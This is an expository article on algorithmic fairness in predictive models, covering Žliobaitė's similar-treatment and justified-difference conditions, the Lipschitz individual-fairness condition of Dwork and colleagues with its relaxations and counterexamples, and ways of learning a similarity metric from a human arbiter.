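# Individual fairness and justified group differences in prediction

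## The two conditions for non-discriminatory prediction

Discrimination-aware machine learning is the study of how to build predictive models that do not treat people worse because of traits such as sex or race. Lenders, employers, insurers and courts use predictive models. A trait on which they may not base a decision is called a protected characteristic, or sensitive attribute. Researchers usually take the list of these traits from the law, but they have to supply their own definition of non-discrimination that a computer can check.

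In *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning*, the computer scientist Indrė Žliobaitė (2015) proposed two conditions for non-discriminatory prediction. The similar-treatment condition says that people who are alike in their non-protected characteristics (anything else on record about them, such as income, education or working hours) should get similar predictions. The justified-difference condition allows predictions to differ between groups only as far as non-protected characteristics justify the difference.

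A predictive model is a decision rule that a learning algorithm extracts from historical data. A credit model, for example, takes a person's income, credit history and employment status and outputs a level of risk. Other models output a yes or no, a rank, or a number such as an interest rate. Discrimination can arise only when some outputs are better to receive than others, as a loan at 3% is better than one at 5%.

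Such a model can discriminate even if nobody intends harm. If the historical data record loan officers' decisions, the algorithm learns to imitate those decisions, including any prejudice in them. Bias can also enter earlier, through the information that decision-makers relied on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* gives the example of an employer who wants reliable staff and relies on references from earlier employers. If those employers were quicker to call a woman unreliable than a man for missing the same few days, a model trained on the references will rate women lower. Even accurate records can perpetuate past discrimination, because it affects what people now earn and own. Refusing to distinguish between people at all would not solve the problem, because everyone would then have the same credit rating, as Žliobaitė points out in the University of Helsinki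 interview *Algorithms can be biased if trained on biased data*.

### Direct and indirect discrimination

The two conditions follow the legal distinction between direct and indirect discrimination. Better Regulation's *Article 2 Concept of discrimination* (2000) gives the European Union's wording for race, under which direct discrimination occurs when one person is treated less favourably than another "in a comparable situation" on grounds of racial or ethnic origin. For example, a landlord who will not let to a minority tenant discriminates directly. Indirect discrimination occurs when a rule that looks neutral puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. Žliobaitė's example is a nightclub that accepts only a driving licence as identification, which excludes people whose sight is too poor for them to drive.

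Under section 19 of Britain's *Equality Act 2010*, a rule that causes a disadvantage is discriminatory only if whoever applies it "cannot show it to be a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim". Žliobaitė's short legal summary omits this clause, but her definition includes the idea in the word "justified".

American law has a similar pair of terms, disparate treatment and disparate impact, but they match direct and indirect discrimination only loosely. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, note that disparate treatment also includes deliberately using a stand-in for the protected characteristic, such as a literacy test for voters. They warn that a model can satisfy a technical criterion named after a legal concept without meeting the legal standard.

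### Twins and neighbourhoods

The similar-treatment condition is a version of the maxim that like cases should be treated alike, which goes back to Aristotle's account of distributive justice in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. In the translation in Cleveland State University's *Book 5*, Aristotle says that quarrels begin when equals have unequal shares or unequals have equal ones. He considered a distribution just when the ratio between two people's shares matches the ratio between their merits. He added that everyone agrees that shares should follow merit but that people disagree about what merit is. Democrats identify it with free status, oligarchs with wealth or noble birth, and aristocrats with excellence.

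That same disagreement arises in prediction. Somebody has to decide which characteristics make two loan applicants alike. Fleisher argues in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* that this decision depends on a moral judgement about what fairness requires, so using the maxim to define fairness would be circular.

Žliobaitė illustrates the similar-treatment condition with the twin test. If gender is the protected characteristic, identical twins who differ only in gender should receive identical predictions. Real identical twins are almost always of the same sex, so the pair is imaginary, and the test is about what would have happened to the same person with a different gender. Shingaki and Kuroki (2024) read the test this way in *New Proportion Measures of Discrimination Based on Natural Direct and Indirect Effects*. They connect it to *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel*, a 1996 American employment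 case in which the court asked whether the employer would have acted the same if the employee had been of another race and everything else had been equal. In their view, that question cannot be answered from statistics about observed people without a theory of causes.

Redlining shows how a lender can pass the twin test and still do harm. Banks used to refuse loans to residents of selected neighbourhoods. Race was not formally a criterion, but the excluded neighbourhoods had a much higher share of non-white residents than average. Suppose a bank receives applications from 90 white and 10 non-white people in the north of a town, and from 20 white and 80 non-white people in the south. It looks only at the address, approving 60% of applicants from the north and 20% from the south, regardless of race. Twins at the same address have equal chances, so the bank passes the test. Yet it approves 58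 of the 110 white applicants, or 53%, and 22 of the 90 non-white applicants, or 24%.

The address here is a proxy, a non-protected characteristic that carries information about a protected one. Žliobaitė describes the extreme case in which all the white residents live in one neighbourhood, all the non-white residents live in another, and the lender accepts applicants from the first and rejects those from the second. Everyone gets the same decision as their neighbours, and the result is "perfect consistency, but maximum discrimination".

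This is why she calls the similar-treatment condition necessary but not sufficient. After the redlining case, it is hard to dispute that the condition is insufficient, but it is less certain that it is necessary, at least as a description of the law. Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, observes that insurers may charge young drivers more because they make more claims, although age is usually listed as a protected characteristic. Charging two drivers different prices when they differ only in age fails the twin test but breaks no rule.

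The justified-difference condition is meant to identify the bank's discrimination, but it does not require equal approval rates in the two districts. Žliobaitė objects specifically to an "artificial lowering" of the rate in the non-white district. If people in the south have lower incomes and repay less often, some of the gap may be justified, though it is hard to decide how much.

### The formal version

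Write X for a person's non-protected characteristics, S for the protected ones and ŷ for the model's output. E(ŷ|X) is the average output for people with characteristics X; for a yes-or-no decision it is simply the share who get a yes. Žliobaitė's formula for the similar-treatment condition is

E(ŷ|X,S) = E(ŷ|X) for all X and S.

Once X is known, learning a person's sex or race should not change the prediction one expects for them.

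The formula is much weaker than the verbal demand because it compares only people who are identical in X, not people who are similar. A lender could satisfy it by approving everyone who earns 30,000 euros and refusing everyone who earns 29,999, or by approving only applicants whose income is an even number. Ruling out such models requires a limit on how much predictions may differ between people who are close but not identical. One such limit is the Lipschitz condition, under which the predictions for two people may differ by no more than the distance between those people.

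The formula is also very easy to meet. If the model never receives S, its output depends on X alone, and adding S to the left-hand side changes nothing. Computer scientists call this fairness through unawareness, and *Fairness in Machine Learning with Tractable Models* (2019) defines it as any mapping from attributes other than the protected one to a prediction. The redlining bank meets this definition. Hinsch finds that unawareness still dominates law and public debate; Schufa, Germany's largest credit bureau, keeps gender out of its scores. He thinks the strategy is futile for any rich dataset because the data will almost inevitably contain proxies for every protected characteristic. It also doesn't always help the group it is supposed to protect. Women cause fewer traffic accidents than men on average, but an insurer that ignores gender charges them the same.

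Another weakness is that the equation excludes no model when X reveals S completely, as the address does in the fully segregated town. Conditioning on S then adds no information, so the equation holds even for a model that uses recorded race directly.

Everything else therefore rests on the justified-difference condition, which Žliobaitė writes as follows:

if E(X|S) ≠ E(X), then E(ŷ|X) = e\*(ŷ|X).

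If the groups differ in their non-protected characteristics, the average prediction for people with characteristics X must equal a justified value, e\*. A short calculation explains why the constraint falls on E(ŷ|X). When the similar-treatment formula holds, the average prediction for a group s is

E(ŷ|S=s) = Σₓ E(ŷ|X=x) · P(X=x|S=s).

In words, the group's prediction is the average of the predictions for each kind of person, weighted by how common that kind is in the group. For the white applicants above, this gives 0.6 × 90/110 + 0.2 × 20/110, or 53%. The bank does not control who lives where, but it does control the 60% and 20% predictions, and the similar-treatment formula places no limit on either.

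Žliobaitė does not specify e\*. She describes it only as a constraint and calls finding and justifying it "non-trivial and very challenging". Statistical methods can estimate a candidate e\* once somebody has decided which characteristics count as legitimate reasons, but the formula does not help with that decision.

Its wording has two smaller gaps. The first is that the "if" clause compares averages, while the accompanying text refers to independence, a stronger property. If everyone in one group earns 30,000 euros, while half of the other group earns 10,000 and half earns 50,000, the averages match and the constraint never applies. Yet a cut-off at 40,000 approves nobody in the first group and half of the second. The second gap is that the verbal condition sets a ceiling ("only as large as justified"), while the formula sets an exact value. A lender who narrows a group difference to less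 than the justified amount therefore meets the verbal condition but violates the formula.

### The protected characteristic in training

Žliobaitė allows the protected characteristic in training but not as an input to the finished model. A model that takes gender as an input can give the twins different predictions, which would violate the similar-treatment condition. She concedes that the same input may help to prevent indirect discrimination.

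During training, an algorithm needs data on each person's group membership to keep the difference between two groups within bounds. A model trained without that information may avoid discriminating, but only by chance.

Deleting the column before training can also leave discrimination in the model, as it can in ordinary regression. Suppose that past employers paid 30,000 euros, plus 10,000 for a degree, minus 5,000 for belonging to an ethnic minority. The minority and the majority are equally large, and 80% of the majority and 20% of the minority have degrees. An algorithm trained on data that includes degrees but not ethnicity finds average pay of 39,000 with a degree and 26,000 without one. It estimates that a degree is worth 13,000, because most people without degrees also belonged to the minority and were paid 5,000 less for it. Its average predictions for the two groups differ by 7,800.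 An algorithm trained with both columns recovers the true 10,000 and puts the ethnic penalty in a separate term, which the developer can delete before anyone uses the model. The average predictions then differ by 6,000, all of it due to degrees. The other 1,800 in the first model came from past discrimination, which was included in the estimated value of a degree.

Lipton and colleagues object to methods that use the protected characteristic in training but withhold it when making predictions. If a function g recovers S from X, then any rule f(X,S) can be rewritten as f(X,g(X)), which doesn't take S as an input but which they consider just as legally suspect. More often, X reveals S only in part. They simulated this case with 2,000 job applicants whose past hiring had depended only on work experience, which averaged about 5 years for women and 11 for men. Such a method brought the hiring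 rates of men and women close together by rewarding long hair, so some short-haired women lost jobs they would otherwise have got, while some long-haired men gained jobs.

The example is artificial, but it shows that a model can satisfy the similar-treatment formula, because hair length is part of X, and still sort people by something irrelevant to the job. It counts most strongly against using training data to force equal hiring rates. Estimating a penalty in order to remove it, as in the salary case, does not push an algorithm to use hair length.

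### Three criteria for groups

Equal hiring rates are one of several standards that compare groups directly, and three of them recur throughout the literature.

- **Statistical parity** requires that favourable predictions be equally frequent in every group, or, as *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) puts it formally, that the output be independent of the protected characteristic.
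- **Equalised odds** requires the groups to have the same false positive rate (the share of people without the predicted trait whom the model flags as having it) and the same false negative rate (the share of people with the trait whom it misses).
- **Calibration within groups** requires that, among the members of any group who receive a score p, a share p turn out to have the trait.

Equalised odds and calibration depend on people's actual outcomes, such as whether they repay a loan or commit another crime. Neither of Žliobaitė's formulas includes these outcomes, so they can enter only through e\*.

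The dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, shows how little the similar-treatment formula helps to decide whether a prediction is fair. COMPAS does not take race as an input. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Black and white defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend, which is close to what calibration requires. But among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were significantly more likely to have been scored as high risk, which violates equalised odds. Defenders and critics of the tool could both appeal to treating like cases alike, because the defenders counted two people as alike if they had the same score, while the critics counted them as alike if they later behaved in the same way.

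## Similar treatment as a limit on differences in prediction

A regulator could decide who counts as alike before anyone builds a model. The best-known formal version of the similar-treatment condition depends on such a decision. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, start from a similarity metric d, a function that gives the distance d(x, y) between two people x and y for a particular task. For a loan, two applicants who are equally able to repay might be at distance 0, and a very safe and a very risky applicant at distance 1. The difference in how the lender treats two people may then be no larger than the distance between them. Dwork and colleagues wanted the metric to be public, and expected a regulator to impose it or a civil rights organisation to propose it. Finding a defensible metric is hard, so suppose for now that the regulator has one.

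In symbols, a classifier M has to satisfy

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y) for every pair of people x and y.

The Lipschitz condition in its original form is D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y), where M(x) lists the probability of each outcome for person x, D measures how far apart two such lists are, and d measures how different two people are. *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* (2026) still treats this form as canonical. Some researchers write L · d(x, y) on the right-hand side. *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026) points out that, on a finite dataset of distinct people, any model satisfies that version if L is large enough. The inequality therefore restricts the model only once L is fixed, usually at 1.

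Fleisher gives an example from college admissions. Two applicants have similar grades and test scores and come from the same school, but one has a less wealthy family. If the metric ignores family wealth, the distance between them is small, say 0.01. A model that gives the wealthier applicant a 0.9 chance of admission and the other a 0.7 chance violates the condition, because the 0.2 difference in their chances is larger than the distance between them.

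The redlining bank also fails the condition if the metric ignores addresses. Its approval rates are 60% in the north and 20% in the south, which the condition allows only if every northern applicant is at least 0.4 away from every southern one. Two people with the same income and credit history would be much closer than that.

*A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) proves that the Lipschitz condition is equivalent to a limit on how much one person's prediction changes when their features change. If the features move by a distance of ρ, the prediction may change by at most L times ρ. The twin test is similar, but it changes only gender and requires the prediction to stay the same. The Lipschitz condition guarantees this only if the metric puts the twins at distance 0.

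### Why the decisions have to be random

M gives each person a chance of a yes because firm yes-or-no decisions would make the condition almost impossible to meet. If the only possible chances are 0 and 1, any two people less than 1 apart must get the same decision. If applicants vary smoothly from the weakest to the strongest, each must get the same decision as a close neighbour, and this links everyone in the range. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues (2025) note in *What's Individual about Individual Fairness?* that only constant rules, which accept everyone or reject everyone, meet the condition on data like these. With random decisions, the chance of a yes can rise gradually from the weakest applicant to the strongest.

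One drawback of randomness is that two identical applicants who each have a 60% chance may get different answers, and neither has a complaint under the condition. Gradually changing chances also seem absurd for some decisions. Fleisher reports an argument by Johnson and Jordan (2018) that distance-based rules of this kind forbid sharp cut-offs such as a minimum driving age. Someone who is a day too young to drive is almost identical to someone who is just old enough, so the two would need almost the same chance of a licence.

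Dwork and colleagues consider two ways to measure D. The total variation distance is half the sum of the differences in probability over all outcomes a:

D_tv(P, Q) = ½ Σₐ |P(a) − Q(a)|.

For a yes-or-no decision, the distance is the difference between two people's chances of a yes. It can also be measured for three outcomes, as when a bank's website shows each visitor one of three credit cards. If the probabilities of the cards are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for one visitor and 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 for another, the distance is 0.1.

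The relative ℓ∞ distance uses ratios instead:

D∞(P, Q) = the largest value, over all outcomes a, of log max{P(a)/Q(a), Q(a)/P(a)}.

The choice matters most for rare outcomes. If one visitor has a 1% chance of seeing a very good offer and another has 0.1%, the total variation distance is only 0.009. But the first visitor is ten times as likely to see the offer, so the relative distance is log 10, or about 2.3.

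Dwork and colleagues thought the relative distance potentially better because it has no upper bound. Total variation never exceeds 1, so d has to run from almost 0 for similar people to almost 1 for dissimilar ones. With the relative distance, a regulator can put two very different people at a distance far above 1, and the condition then hardly restricts how a lender treats them. For any given d, the relative version is stricter. Under it, a lender can't approve one person with certainty while another has any chance of refusal, because the ratio between their chances of refusal would be infinite. The use of ratios comes from differential privacy, a standard for releasing statistics without revealing much about any one person in the database. Dwork and colleagues show that differential privacy is a special case of their condition, with databases in place of people.

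### The lender's best option under the limit

Treating everyone identically always satisfies the condition, so the condition alone does not determine which classifier to use. Dwork and colleagues leave that choice to the decision-maker, whom they call the vendor. The vendor states how much it would lose from each outcome for each person, and the best classifier is whichever one satisfies the condition with the lowest expected loss. Two vendors can get opposite results under the same metric, because one advertiser may want people with good credit and another may want people with poor credit. The vendor need not be trustworthy, because a separate party holds the data and does the classifying.

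Finding the best classifier is a linear program, a problem in which both the quantity to optimise and the limits are weighted sums of the unknowns. Computers solve such problems efficiently. Here the unknowns are the probabilities. For a yes-or-no decision, with p(x) as x's chance of a yes, each pair of people adds two inequalities:

p(x) − p(y) ≤ d(x, y) and p(y) − p(x) ≤ d(x, y).

The relative distance also gives linear constraints. For any two people x and y, each one's probability of an outcome may be at most e^(d(x, y)) times the other's, and that factor is fixed once d is known. The linear program gets large, though, because 10,000 applicants form about 50 million pairs.

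Consider a lender with three applicants. Approving A earns the lender 10, approving B loses 4 and approving C loses 5. The distances are d(A,B) = 0.1, d(B,C) = 0.3 and d(A,C) = 0.4. Without the limit, the lender approves only A and earns 10. Under the limit, it chooses approval chances a, b and c to maximise

10a − 4b − 5c,

with no two chances further apart than the people are. The best choice is a = 1, b = 0.9 and c = 0.6, which earns 10 − 3.6 − 3 = 3.4 on average. To check that nothing does better, rewrite the sum as a + 4(a − b) + 5(a − c). The three terms can be at most 1, 0.4 and 2. With firm decisions the lender would have to approve all three applicants, for a profit of 1, or none.

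The limit costs this lender about two-thirds of its profit, and B and C benefit. It doesn't always help the weaker applicants, though. If approving C lost 7 instead of 5, the most profitable approval chances for A, B and C would be 0.4, 0.3 and 0, with an expected profit of 2.8. The lender would then refuse A, its one good customer, more than half the time because lending to C had become more costly. It also wouldn't help the lender if the regulator moved A and C further apart. Even with d(A,C) = 1, the limits between A and B and between B and C would keep A's and C's chances within 0.4 of each other.

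Because the full condition can be restrictive, some researchers apply it only to people who are already close. *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* describes this local version as a trade-off between fairness and efficiency. Suppose the lender has to meet the condition only for pairs up to 0.2 apart. The condition still applies to A and B but no longer constrains C, and the best chances for A, B and C become 1, 0.9 and 0, worth 6.4. The chances of B and C now differ by 0.9, although they are only 0.3 apart. An auditor would approve this model when checking pairs up to 0.2 apart but reject it when checking pairs up to 0.35 apart. *Is Fairness Truly Fair?* (2026) finds that most work under-specifies this maximum distance or lets it vary with the method, and attributes inconsistent evaluations to this practice.

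### Tolerating small and rare violations

The linear program covers a fixed list of people. A bank usually wants to train a model on past applicants and apply it to new ones. Rothblum and Yona (2018), in *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning*, point out that perfect compliance on a sample does not guarantee perfect compliance in the population. Suppose one person in 100,000 belongs to some minority and the bank has data on 1,000 people. There is a 99% chance that none of them belong to the minority. If none do, a model that discriminates against every member of the minority can still satisfy the condition perfectly on the training data.

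Rothblum and Yona therefore tolerate some violations. Their approximate metric-fairness requires

Pr[ |h(x) − h(x′)| > d(x, x′) + γ ] ≤ α,

where h(x) is x's chance of a yes and x and x′ are two people drawn at random from the population. The slack γ is an excess too small to count, and α is the share of pairs that may exceed even that. This version does carry over. If the class of possible models is not too flexible and one of them meets the requirement on a large enough sample, then with high probability it meets it in the population with slightly larger values of α and γ. Halving either of these extra allowances roughly quadruples the number of people that the bank needs in its sample.

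Searching directly for models with few violations is hard, so Rothblum and Yona instead limit the average excess, the amount by which the difference in predictions exceeds d. If that average is at most αγ, no more than a share α of pairs can have an excess above γ.

Rothblum and Yona also proved that the strict condition can make an easy learning problem intractable. Under the first metric in their construction, each person has one hidden counterpart at distance 0, and all other pairs are at distance 1. The correct answer is yes for one counterpart and no for the other, so a perfectly fair model, which must treat them identically, is wrong half the time. Under the second metric, nobody has a counterpart, and a simple rule based on one feature is both perfectly fair and perfectly accurate. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can tell which of the two metrics it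 has received. An efficient algorithm that must never be unfair can therefore do little better than random guessing under either metric. Rothblum and Yona acknowledge that the metrics are arguably contrived, and a realistic metric might not cause this problem.

The approximate version avoids this difficulty because two people drawn at random are almost never counterparts. But a model can then give every person the opposite decision from their exact equal and still count as approximately fair. The approximate version doesn't protect small groups either. With α at 1%, a group that makes up 0.5% of the population, or 5,000 people in a city of a million, appears in just under 1% of all pairs, so a bank could treat all of its members arbitrarily badly. Rothblum and Yona acknowledge that their guarantee protects neither individuals nor small groups. This is a weakness in a criterion that was meant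 to improve on group averages.

Kim, Reingold and Rothblum (2018), in *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness*, relax the condition differently, for an algorithm that can learn the distances for only a sample of pairs. They require the limit to hold on average, up to a small slack, within each of many sets of pairs. If the only set consisted of pairs from two racial groups with very different average credit scores, a lender could favour unqualified members of one group over qualified members of the other and still meet the limit on average. Kim and colleagues therefore use a huge collection of overlapping sets, such as all those that a short decision tree can pick out. The number of distances needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of sets.

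These averages also constrain individual pairs when a set contains people who are close together. If the average distance in a set is 0.02 and the slack is 0.03, predictions differ by at most 0.05 on average, so they can differ by more than 0.2 in at most a quarter of the pairs.

### What makes a criterion individual

Ben-David and colleagues tried to define exactly how individual fairness differs from group fairness. They argue that any fairness criterion has to compare people. Suppose a university rejects an applicant who later graduates with distinction somewhere else. The degree suggests that the university made a mistake, but it does not show that the university treated the applicant unfairly. If the university had admitted a friend from the same school who had lower grades, that would be much better evidence of unfairness.

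In their account, a fairness criterion is individual if there is some number k such that, whenever a model violates the criterion, a set of at most k people is enough to prove it. Any other model that makes the same decisions about those people must then be unfair too, whoever else is in the population and however they are treated. For the Lipschitz condition, k is 2, because two people whose chances are further apart than d allows violate the condition regardless of anyone else.

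Statistical parity provides no such proof. If a bank approves 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the approval rates are unequal. Adding 20 more women, all approved, would bring both rates to 50% without changing any of the original 200 decisions.

Other criteria also pass the test. Ben-David and colleagues suggest a convexity requirement, under which a college that accepts several applicants must also accept anyone whose features lie between theirs. With two features, such as grades and test scores, three accepted applicants and a rejected one inside the triangle they form are enough to prove a violation. But approximate metric-fairness fails the test, because any one badly treated pair may belong to the share α of pairs that the criterion tolerates.

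Finite evidence helps anyone who wants to bring a complaint, but it is less useful when decisions are randomized. A rejected applicant knows the result but not the chance of being accepted. Two similar applicants who receive different results cannot show that their chances differed unless someone discloses those chances.

Ben-David and colleagues also object that the Lipschitz condition forbids a large gap between two similar people without specifying which of them was mistreated. Suppose a college accepts one of 100 similar applicants and rejects the rest. Intuitively, the 99 rejected applicants have a grievance. But the smallest change that satisfies the condition is to reject the accepted applicant too, which makes that person worse off and nobody better off.

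### Rejecting everyone and shifting every score

Fleisher's first counterexample is an extreme version of this remedy, an admissions system that recommends rejecting every applicant. It treats similar people similarly, but applicants who could have succeeded at college can rightly call the result unfair. In the second counterexample, developers build a system that scores people's risk of reoffending and make it satisfy the condition. They then add the same large amount to everyone's score. The system still satisfies the condition because the differences between scores haven't changed, but everyone now looks more dangerous for no reason.

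One could reply that these systems are unjust or harmful without being *unfair*. The account by Ben-David and colleagues supports this reply, since it treats a wrong that involves no comparison as a different kind of wrong. Fleisher rejects the reply. On John Rawls's influential theory, justice is fairness, and on many accounts fairness requires being able to justify to people how one treats them. Besides, nobody would correct a rejected applicant who used the word "unfair". This part of the dispute is largely about a word, and Fleisher's final argument doesn't depend on it. If a model can satisfy the condition and still be plainly impermissible, satisfying the condition is not enough, whatever the remaining wrong is called.

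The vendor's own interests give it some reason not to reject everyone, since the lender with three applicants would lose a profit of 3.4 by doing so. Räz (2023), in *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness*, makes a similar point about the loss of accuracy, and adds that universal rejection need not be discrimination, since it need not put any group at a relative disadvantage.

Shifting everyone's score by the same amount can exclude many members of one group if the cut-off stays fixed. Suppose an employer hires everyone who scores at least 0.5, and many members of one group score between 0.5 and 0.6. Lowering all scores by 0.1 excludes them without changing the difference between any two people's scores. Räz concedes that this works only for an employer who controls both the scores and the cut-off, and that whoever shifts the scores would normally shift the cut-off too.

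A cut-off can also break the limit by itself. If the lender approved everyone whose calculated chance was at least 0.95, A would get a loan and B would not, so a difference of 0.1 would become 1. Dwork and colleagues proved that later processing preserves the condition, but their result concerns what a vendor does with an outcome it has already drawn at random, whereas a cut-off acts on the chances themselves.

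### Folding a score

Räz also proved that a model can satisfy the condition while ranking people in the wrong order. Suppose a score from 0 to 1 measures how well candidates suit a job and satisfies the condition. The scale can be folded like a strip of paper at 0.5 and again at 0.7. Scores below 0.5 stay the same. A score x between 0.5 and 0.7 becomes 1 − x, which reverses the order in that range. Scores above 0.7 drop by 0.4.

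| Original score | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the fold | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Candidates with 0.6 and 0.7 now have 0.4 and 0.3, so the better candidate ranks lower. They are still 0.1 apart, and if the limit held for them before, it holds now. Räz proves this for every pair of scores by going through the six possible combinations of positions. Two scores in the same section of the strip stay exactly as far apart as they were. Two scores in different sections can only move closer together, because folding a strip of paper never pulls two points on it apart. Writing φ for the fold,

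|φ(M(x)) − φ(M(y))| ≤ |M(x) − M(y)| ≤ d(x, y).

An employer could use the fold against a group whose members are concentrated in the reversed section. Suppose that 40% of one group and 10% of another score 0.7, and everyone else scores 0.4. The fold lowers the first group's average from 0.52 to 0.36 and the second's from 0.43 to 0.39, so the first group now has the lower average.

A less drastic manipulation moves every score in the section down to 0.5 and lowers all higher scores by 0.2. It produces half the effect on group averages. It never puts a worse candidate above a better one, so a check for reversed rankings would not detect it. Räz thinks something similar could happen by accident when a developer normalises scores.

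One practice that Dwork and colleagues hoped to prevent was a firm deliberately selecting unqualified people from a minority, which it could later use to justify excluding the minority altogether. Räz notes that a folded score can satisfy their condition and still set up this self-fulfilling prophecy.

If two groups have very similar distributions of scores, an employer cannot use this manipulation to harm one without harming the other about as much. It also reduces accuracy, so an employer who only wants good staff has no reason to try it. But Dwork and colleagues designed their framework so that nobody needs to trust the vendor, and it accepts any loss function, including one chosen to do harm.

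The fold is possible because the condition limits how much treatment can differ but doesn't require it to differ. An inverse Lipschitz condition, which sets a minimum difference, would rule out the fold because it gives the same score to candidates who had scored 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8.

### When the data distinguish everyone

Räz also argues that the choice of features can make the condition too weak. If the data include photographs, fingerprints or DNA, no two people have the same record. If the metric then puts any two people with different records at distance 1, every model satisfies the condition, including one that approves loans by race, because total variation never exceeds 1. A metric that puts everyone at distance 0, by contrast, permits only constant models. Less crude metrics can have the same weakness as the first, to the extent that they give weight to features that set individuals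 apart.

Basing the metric on outcomes does not necessarily help. Räz considers a rule that two people with the same true chances of an outcome, such as being suitable for a job, must get the same predictions. But with rich enough data, almost everyone may have slightly different chances, and the rule would then apply to almost no pairs of people.

This is a weaker objection to Dwork and colleagues than the fold. They never proposed the condition without a metric, and a regulator who considers fingerprints irrelevant to credit can leave them out of the metric. Räz grants that making people state their choices about fairness openly is useful, but questions why they should express those choices as distances, when one could also require a model to preserve the order of candidates. The fold supports his doubt because it works under any metric, even one that measures similarity perfectly.

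### A necessary condition, or one tool among several

Fleisher concludes that similar treatment is "at best" a necessary condition for fairness, and recommends the Lipschitz condition as one tool among several. Räz would combine it with group criteria, since each can prevent some manipulations that the other permits. Dwork and colleagues made a stronger claim, writing that they "capture fairness" by the principle of similar treatment. But they also worked out how to add statistical parity when two groups are so far apart under d that the Lipschitz condition does not already imply it.

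Žliobaitė claimed only that the similar-treatment condition was necessary, so none of these counterexamples refutes her definition. But they make her justified-difference condition important, and it excludes only some of the predictions that the Lipschitz limit allows. Rejecting everyone, or raising everyone's risk score by the same amount, creates no difference between groups and so cannot add to a difference that was already justified. Her verbal definition therefore cannot exclude either case, though her formula could, because it requires an exact justified value.

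A folded score violates the justified-difference condition if it creates an unjustified group difference, as it may when one group's average falls from 0.52 to 0.36 and the other's barely changes. But if the two groups have identical score distributions, the fold ranks better candidates below worse ones equally in both groups. The group averages stay equal and similar people still get similar scores, so the model meets both verbal conditions.

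## Where the measure of similarity comes from

The Lipschitz condition limits how differently a model may treat two people based on their distance under a similarity metric, so whoever writes the metric decides most of what the condition forbids. A lender may treat two people very differently if they differ in a characteristic that has a large weight in the metric, but may not treat them differently because of a characteristic whose weight is zero.

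Take three loan applicants, with income and length of credit history both rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Applicant | Income | Credit history |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Ben | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Cara | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Let the distance between two applicants be

d = √( w₁ · (difference in income)² + w₂ · (difference in history)² ).

With both weights at 1, Ana is 0.3 from Cara and 0.6 from Ben, so she counts as more similar to Cara than to Ben. If the regulator lowers the weight on credit history to 0.04, Ana is 0.12 from Ben and still 0.3 from Cara. If the lender gives Ben a 90% chance of a loan, it must give Ana at least a 30% chance under the original weights and at least 78% under the new ones.

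Suppose Ana's credit history is short because she immigrated two years ago. Repayment records can help determine whether that makes her a greater risk, but not whether she should bear the cost of any extra risk. The weight given to credit history depends on both answers.

Dwork and colleagues wanted the metric to stay open to discussion and continual refinement after its publication. Ideally it would reflect who is truly similar for the task, and otherwise it would be the best approximation that society could agree on. They pointed out that many institutions already use some kind of metric, such as a credit score or a college's formula for combining grades with test scores.

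Dwork and colleagues also suggested that machine learning can estimate distances between members of the same group, but that comparisons across groups may need human insight. One could build a metric for the general population and then match each member of the protected group to someone in the general population whose situation is equivalent. They also asked how many distances a panel of experts, whose time is expensive, would have to supply before a computer could estimate the rest, but did not answer the question.

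### Asking a human arbiter

Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, proposes learning the measure from a human arbiter, a fair-minded person who knows the task, has no explicit biases and can recognise similarity without defining it. The arbiter answers two kinds of question: whether person a is closer to b or to c, and how far apart a and b are as a number. People are not used to giving consistent numerical distances, so the method uses as few questions of the second kind as possible.

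It starts with one reference person, r. The arbiter compares the other applicants two at a time, judging which is closer to r, until a computer can sort everyone by distance from r. The arbiter then gives a number for the first and last people in the list. If the numbers differ by more than a tolerance α, the computer splits the list in half and repeats the step on each half. Otherwise everyone in that stretch gets the first person's number. The estimated distance between two applicants is the difference between their distances from r:

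d_r(x, y) = |d(r, x) − d(r, y)|.

This estimate can exceed the true distance only by the rounding error, which is at most α, because a detour is never shorter than the direct route (the triangle inequality). Ilvento calls such an underestimate a submetric. Any model that stays within the limits set by the submetric also stays within those set by the true distances, to within α.

The number of comparisons grows in proportion to N log N for N people, while the number of numerical answers grows only with log N or 1/α, whichever is larger. This requires far fewer questions than asking about every pair, but sorting 10,000 applicants still takes about 120,000 comparisons, or about eight working weeks for the arbiter at ten seconds each. Ilvento therefore proposes questioning the arbiter about a sample and training a model to predict whether a new person lies within a given distance of r. This works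 only if such predictions are learnable, which she assumes.

Underestimating distances errs towards equal treatment, even for people who are very different. If two applicants are each 0.5 from r, their estimated distance is 0, although they could be as much as 1 apart. The lender could then have to give a very safe and a very risky applicant the same chance of a loan. Adding more reference people improves the estimates, because the computer can use the largest one for each pair. In one of Ilvento's illustrations, 31% of people each have at least 4% of the population within 0.1 of them. By her formula, about 155 randomly chosen reference people would give a 95% chance that everyone in that 31% is within 0.3 of at least one reference person. Even then, estimated distances involving those people could be up to 0.6 too low, on a scale from 0 to 1. Ilvento describes her bounds as conservative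 and meant to show that the approach can work.

Her main results also require an arbiter whose judgments never change or contradict each other, and if there are several arbiters, they must agree on everything. A relaxed version allows the arbiter to call a comparison too close to decide and to give numbers that are off by a limited amount, but the estimated distances are then less accurate.

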